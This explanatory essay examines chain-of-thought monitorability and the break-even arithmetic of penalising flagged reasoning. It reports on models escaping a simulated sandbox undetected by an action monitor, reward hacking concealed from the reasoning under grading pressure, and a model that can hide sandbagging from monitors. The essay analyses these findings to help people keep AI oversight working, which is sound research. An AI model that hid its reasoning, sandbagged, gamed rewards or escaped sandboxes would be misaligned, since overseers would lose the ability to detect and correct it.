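These results have limitations. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was a noticeable outlier. It measured capability on the same kinds of task it used in training, and it ignored waiting time, which matters if a customer has to wait for thousands of extra tokens. The method is also little help to a developer who already runs its largest model at full effort, since a smaller model may be unable to match that however long it reasons.

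The developer can undo this choice at any time by switching models, but a reward that teaches a model to hide its reasoning is much harder to undo. Avoiding that reward also doesn't use extra compute on every answer.

### Why reasoning is becoming less informative

In December 2025, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its safety documentation for the model, quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than for earlier models. Some of the decline comes from Astra writing less. But when a prompt mentions a monitor that reads its reasoning, Astra can also shorten that reasoning disproportionately while misbehaving.

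OpenAI then studied two properties that could make reasoning less useful to a monitor. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing any reasoning. CoT controllability is how well it can follow restrictions on its reasoning, such as leaving out a topic. OpenAI calls them imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that can skip written reasoning or leave things out of it may not do so in normal use.

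No-CoT capability rises as pretraining improves. Developers measure pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens before seeing it. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. One plausible reason is that many texts state a result without the working, and predicting the result well requires doing some of the working internally.

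Architecture also affects how much of a model's reasoning a monitor can read. Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses in detail. A model with this design passes its internal state through some of its layers several times before writing the next token. If a 60-layer model repeats 20 of its layers twice more, each token goes through the equivalent of 100 consecutive layers, so the model can take more steps before it has to write anything down. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that the effect on monitoring has been minimal.

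Controllability has risen even more sharply. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking kept to the restriction 1.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell with more reinforcement learning. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability.

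| Cause | What it increases | Does it involve grading the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining (lower perplexity) | No-CoT capability | No |
| Some changes of architecture | No-CoT capability | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability | Apparently not in Astra's case |
| Model-generated training data | Controllability | Not directly, though a new model might inherit the effects of earlier grading |

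OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on its reasoning or to its architecture. The blog post disputes part of this because the decline is larger than the earlier trend would predict. It suggests that pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

Another reason to doubt that intelligence explains everything is that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control over its reasoning than any newer model, according to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, October 2026). If so, developers' training choices also matter, and some of the loss may be avoidable.

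### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

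*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. In an earlier, hurried test of Astra, AISI had warned that such an estimate might be too high if the model had seen the problems in training.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often they leave such content out in ordinary use.

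AISI also tested a monitor that could see models' actions but not their reasoning. The models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with 32% for an unidentified newer model, code-named Derwent, and less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

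If 45% of attempts went unnoticed, the monitor's recall over all attempts was at most 55%. A monitor that could read the reasoning might have done better, so the reasoning can keep its value even if models become harder to monitor overall. It loses value only if it becomes less informative faster than the actions do. METR found that how well a monitor did without the reasoning depended on how capable it was relative to the model it was monitoring. Action monitoring will therefore get worse if the strongest models improve faster than the models that monitor them.

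The evidence on monitoring actions is mixed, however. The action monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated operations, and OpenAI's action monitors worked better on Astra than on its predecessor.

### How far cheating must fall to break even

A penalty on flagged reasoning reduces cheating but can leave a monitor with little more than the actions to go on. Whether it lowers the number of undetected cheats depends on the size of each effect. If a share p of N runs involve cheating and a monitor has recall R, then

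missed cheats = N × p × (1 − R).

In the table, 2% of 10,000 runs involve cheating. Baker and colleagues measured the recall figures with and without the reasoning, but the cheating rates are illustrative.

| Policy | Cheats | Recall | Missed cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungraded reasoning | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| Penalty that halves cheating | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Penalty that cuts cheating to an eighth | 25 | 60% | 10 |

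Halving the cheating quadruples the number of missed cheats. To break even, the new rate of cheating p′ and the new recall R′ must satisfy

p′ / p = (1 − R) / (1 − R′) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 1/8.

The penalty has to cut cheating eightfold whatever the original rate of cheating. Less is at stake with a better-behaved model that cheats in only 0.2% of runs, because the monitor misses one cheat instead of ten.

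This calculation assumes every cheat does the same harm and someone stops each one the monitor catches. It leaves out false alarms and uses the same recall for all cheats, although the two measured figures come from two simple tricks in one training run. It also assumes the penalty makes the reasoning useless to a monitor. A mild penalty might leave some of its value intact, while reassuring reasoning could mislead the monitor and push recall below 60%.

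The calculation also depends on the penalty reducing cheating, which grading doesn't always do. Cheng quotes a safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon that describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the reward put pressure on the chain of thought. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

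If those changes are applied to the 200 cheats in the example, a monitor that catches every cheat the reasoning mentions and no others would miss 22 of 200 cheats before the pressure and 92 of 252 after it. The second figure is rough because the 26% is only an indirect measure of how much hacking increased. But this model ended up both cheating more and hiding it more, and in that case there is no break-even point.

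A process reward model needs a different comparison, because developers would use it to raise accuracy. Suppose it adds two percentage points, or 200 correct solutions in 10,000 runs, and the model still cheats in 2% of runs, or 200. If the monitor's recall fell from 95% to 60%, it would miss 80 cheats instead of 10. The developer would then be worse off overall if each of the 70 additional undetected cheats did more than about three times as much harm as each additional correct solution did good. If recall fell only to 94%, the monitor would miss two more cheats. Nobody has measured which of these drops in recall is more realistic for a large model.

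### Two ways to read the decline

If monitors are becoming less effective for reasons that developers can't easily control, avoiding the losses they can control may matter more. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues in general terms that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. The arithmetic gives this view some support, because each percentage point of recall catches the same number of cheats however much recall has already been lost. With 200 cheats, a one-point drop means missing two more of them, whether recall falls from 95% to 94% or from 75% to 74%.

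Grading the chain of thought also becomes riskier as models get better at controlling it. A model that can already leave a topic out of its reasoning on request has less to learn before it can hide cheating, so a weak penalty might now cause damage that once required a strong one.

The opposite reading is that developers are giving up as much as before and getting less in return. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". According to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond CoT monitoring. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for protecting the chain of thought but, like Korbak and colleagues, doesn't rule out process supervision.

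The break-even calculation shows how quickly the trade-off can change if a monitor's recall with the reasoning falls for reasons unrelated to grading, while its recall from actions alone stays at 60%.

| Recall with ungraded reasoning | Missed out of 200 cheats | Cut in cheating needed to justify a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 times |
| 90% | 20 | 4 times |
| 80% | 40 | 2 times |
| 70% | 60 | 1.3 times |

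At 80% recall, a penalty that halved cheating would break even. At 70%, the same penalty would reduce missed cheats from 60 to 40. But if recall from actions also fell, to 45%, cheating would have to fall by a factor of 11 in the first row, and by a factor of nearly 3 in the third, to break even. A developer therefore has to track both recall figures for each new model, and a drop in recall from the reasoning isn't enough to justify giving up on it.

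The current evidence favours protecting the reasoning. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak reported that monitors still work reliably when they read both Astra's reasoning and its actions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning that a difficult task requires. When Astra had to solve an unrelated maths problem in secret, a monitor with full access detected it every time.

That is reassuring about tasks that a model can't do without writing down the incriminating part, but less so about misbehaviour that requires only innocent notes. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that someone planning a revolution can make good use of a notebook that contains only train schedules.

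The value of reading the reasoning also differs between kinds of misbehaviour. Deleting files or editing tests leaves evidence in a model's actions, but deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, may leave only a wrong answer. If actions reveal none of the sandbagging, a monitor can catch it only by reading the reasoning. A penalty that reduced the monitor's recall from 95% to zero would then have to make sandbagging 20 times rarer to avoid increasing the amount that goes undetected. Astra can already hide sandbagging from monitors when told to, and OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch the model doing this on its own initiative. Ungraded reasoning may therefore already be failing to expose the kind of misbehaviour it has been most useful for detecting.

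Developers willing to make an exception for Bakker and Anwar's reward for informative reasoning might recover some of what monitors have lost.
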